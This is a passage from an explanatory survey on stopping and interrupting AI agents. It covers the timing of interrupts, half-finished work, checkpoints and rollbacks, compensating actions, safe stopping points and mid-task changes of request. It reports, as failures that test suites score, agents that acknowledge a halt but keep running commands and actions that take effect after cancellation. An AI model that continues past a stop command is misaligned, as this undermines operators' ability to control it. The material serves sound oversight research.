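A single run can't show how much people disagree in general. The task was also hard to explain. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions and had to start again with clearer instructions. Modgil later published two corrections, but they concern an automatic monitor in the same paper and don't change the agreement figures.

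The agent eventually fixed the bug without help, so it didn't need an interruption to succeed, though one might have saved time. People could agree more about when to interrupt dangerous actions, because the last step at which harm can be prevented is less a matter of opinion. For ordinary mistakes, scoring a monitor's timing against one person's labels may mostly measure how closely it imitates that person.

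### Half-finished work

The timing of a stop also determines the state in which the agent leaves its work. Suppose an agent is renaming a function in 12 files and the operator stops it after seven. The program worked before the change and would have worked after it, but now it doesn't run. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel but fails to book a car, so the customer has paid for two parts of a trip that cannot go ahead.

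A stopped agent can also block later work. Many programs create a lock, a marker that keeps other programs from changing the same data, and remove it when they finish. Ending a run abruptly can leave its command running and its lock in place, according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for the software that runs agents. The next agent may wait indefinitely, or remove the lock while the old command is still writing. Joshi's own software passed a test checking that no new action starts after a stop, but failed the catalogue's broader requirements for stopping.

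Pressing "stop" may not stop an action that is already under way. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that actions could still take effect after a cancellation or timeout. In some frameworks, resuming a paused run could also repeat an action. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures, but these can't show how common the problem is.

An action may have succeeded even if the agent receives an error message. If a payment request times out, for example, the bank may have received it and only the reply may have been lost. An agent that tries again could pay twice. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that the agent's own record of the request doesn't solve this if the receiving service can't recognise duplicates. Before trying again, the agent has to look for evidence of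 whether the payment went through, for example by checking the account's list of payments.

The work of cleaning up after a stop can change whether stopping is worthwhile. In the earlier example, a wrong stop wastes one hour and a correct one prevents ten hours of damage, so stopping is justified when the probability of damage, p, is above about 9%. If stopping also leaves a half-converted database that takes nine hours to repair, whether or not the alarm was right, stopping is better only when 10p > (1 − p) + 9, which raises the threshold to 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold returns to about 9% if the operator can safely hold the dangerous action until the conversion finishes, or can reverse the conversion automatically.

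### Restoring an earlier state

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's working environment, and a *rollback* returns to it. Coding agents often use Git, a system for tracking versions of files, for this. *DeltaBox* (2026) explains that Git restores the files but not the programs running in memory. After a rollback, a test server could keep running with settings that no longer exist on disk. A full checkpoint has to save the files and the state of running programs together.

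A rollback can't undo an agent's actions in systems that the operator doesn't control. If an agent saves a checkpoint, sends an invoice and then returns to the checkpoint, its records no longer show the invoice, but the customer still has it. The agent may then send it again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), restoring a checkpoint can repeat outside actions unless the system separately records which ones have already taken effect. A restored agent might also reuse a one-time permission. This record has to survive the rollback to prevent both problems.

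Such safeguards are still rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### Compensating actions

An agent can offset an outside effect with a *compensating action*, such as cancelling a booking or refunding a payment. Database researchers developed this approach in the 1980s under the name *saga*. A saga divides a long job into smaller steps, each with its own compensating action. If a step fails, the system usually compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

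RAC, Perera and colleagues' system, adds recovery from failed tool calls to existing agents. It records every tool call. When a call fails, it retries if the fault seems temporary, then looks for another tool, and as a last resort reverses the completed steps and informs the agent. Developers can specify which tool reverses which, or let a language model work it out.

The researchers compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written instructions for recovery, and SagaLLM, which plans the whole job and its compensating actions in advance. The table shows how many of three attempts succeeded on tasks whose instructions didn't mention the fault. All the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

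| Fault | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Third of three flight bookings fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the flight task, the agent had to cancel the first two bookings after the third failed. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, each of the four methods failed all three attempts. Three attempts per task are too few to rank the methods, and the researchers had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it. Still, the results show that even a simple reversal can fail.

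Too much compensation is also a problem. In an extra test without limits on computation, SagaLLM replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. RAC has a different weakness. If it finds no way to reverse a tool's effects, it treats the tool as having no effects, which is wrong for a tool that sends emails.

Compensation doesn't restore the earlier state exactly. An airline may keep a cancellation fee, and a second email can apologise for the first but can't unsend it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends classifying actions in advance as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and requiring explicit permission for actions that can't be compensated at all. *POLAR* (2026) instead scores how reversible each action is before it runs. Either method lets an operator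 reserve the strictest checks for actions the system can't undo.

### Safe stopping points

The EU's AI Act requires a stop procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state". According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), whether an agent has reached such a state depends on which parts of the system the operator stopped and what they preserved. For instance, stopping the language model doesn't stop a command it has already started. The paper also notes that California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

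One way to create safe stopping points is to divide the work into *transactions*, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), the changes from an agent's run become final only if the task meets its conditions. Otherwise, the system reverses or compensates for them. In the earlier example, the agent could rename the function in a separate copy of the program and replace the original only after all 12 files pass their tests. The operator could then stop the agent at any point before the replacement without breaking the program.

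When an alarm comes partway through a group of changes, the system should first hold the suspicious action, then decide whether to finish or undo the rest. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for generating safety tests, describes a safe response to an interruption as one in which the agent makes no further changes, holds or cancels queued operations, saves a checkpoint, reports its status and waits for permission to resume. An agent that acknowledges the interruption but continues working fails the test. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) also scores acknowledging a halt separately from stopping, and counts an agent as stopped only if it runs no further commands.

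### When the user changes the task

Users also interrupt agents to change what they asked for. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models on 165 web tasks. A simulated user added a missing detail, corrected a mistake or withdrew a requirement partway through a run, by default at 60% of its expected length.

Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks after users added a detail, compared with 22 without it. Mistral Large 3 completed 36, compared with 14. The researchers had removed necessary information from the original request and the interruption supplied it, so the improvement doesn't mean that interruptions help. Measuring the harm from interrupting would require comparing these runs with runs that received the complete request at the start.

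Some interruptions coincided with new failures. After receiving the added detail, Opus failed 1 of the 22 tasks it had completed without it, and Mistral failed 5 of 14. These counts are small, so some of the failures may be due to chance.

A typical mistake is to accept the new instruction but keep working with old information. In one task, the user changed the starting point while an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university. In the failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's search field, so its final answer described the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent updated the field and recalculated both times.

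Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models cope worse with late interruptions. The evidence is doubtful because three of the four result rows for DeepSeek-V3.1 match those for Claude Haiku 4.5 in every column, which suggests a copying error. Opus did better with late interruptions, completing 57% of tasks when the change came 80% of the way through the run and 47% when it came at 20%.

An agent doesn't have to start again after every change. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) have it return to the earliest step that conflicts with the new request and keep everything before that. For example, if a user moves a trip from Friday to Saturday after the agent has researched the city, booked a hotel and reserved a restaurant, the agent can keep the research and redo the two bookings. In their tests, this worked as well as restarting and wasted about a tenth as many completed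 steps. They also prove that if an irreversible action conflicts with the new request, no method can fully satisfy it. If the hotel room was non-refundable, the agent can book another night, but it can't recover the money for Friday.
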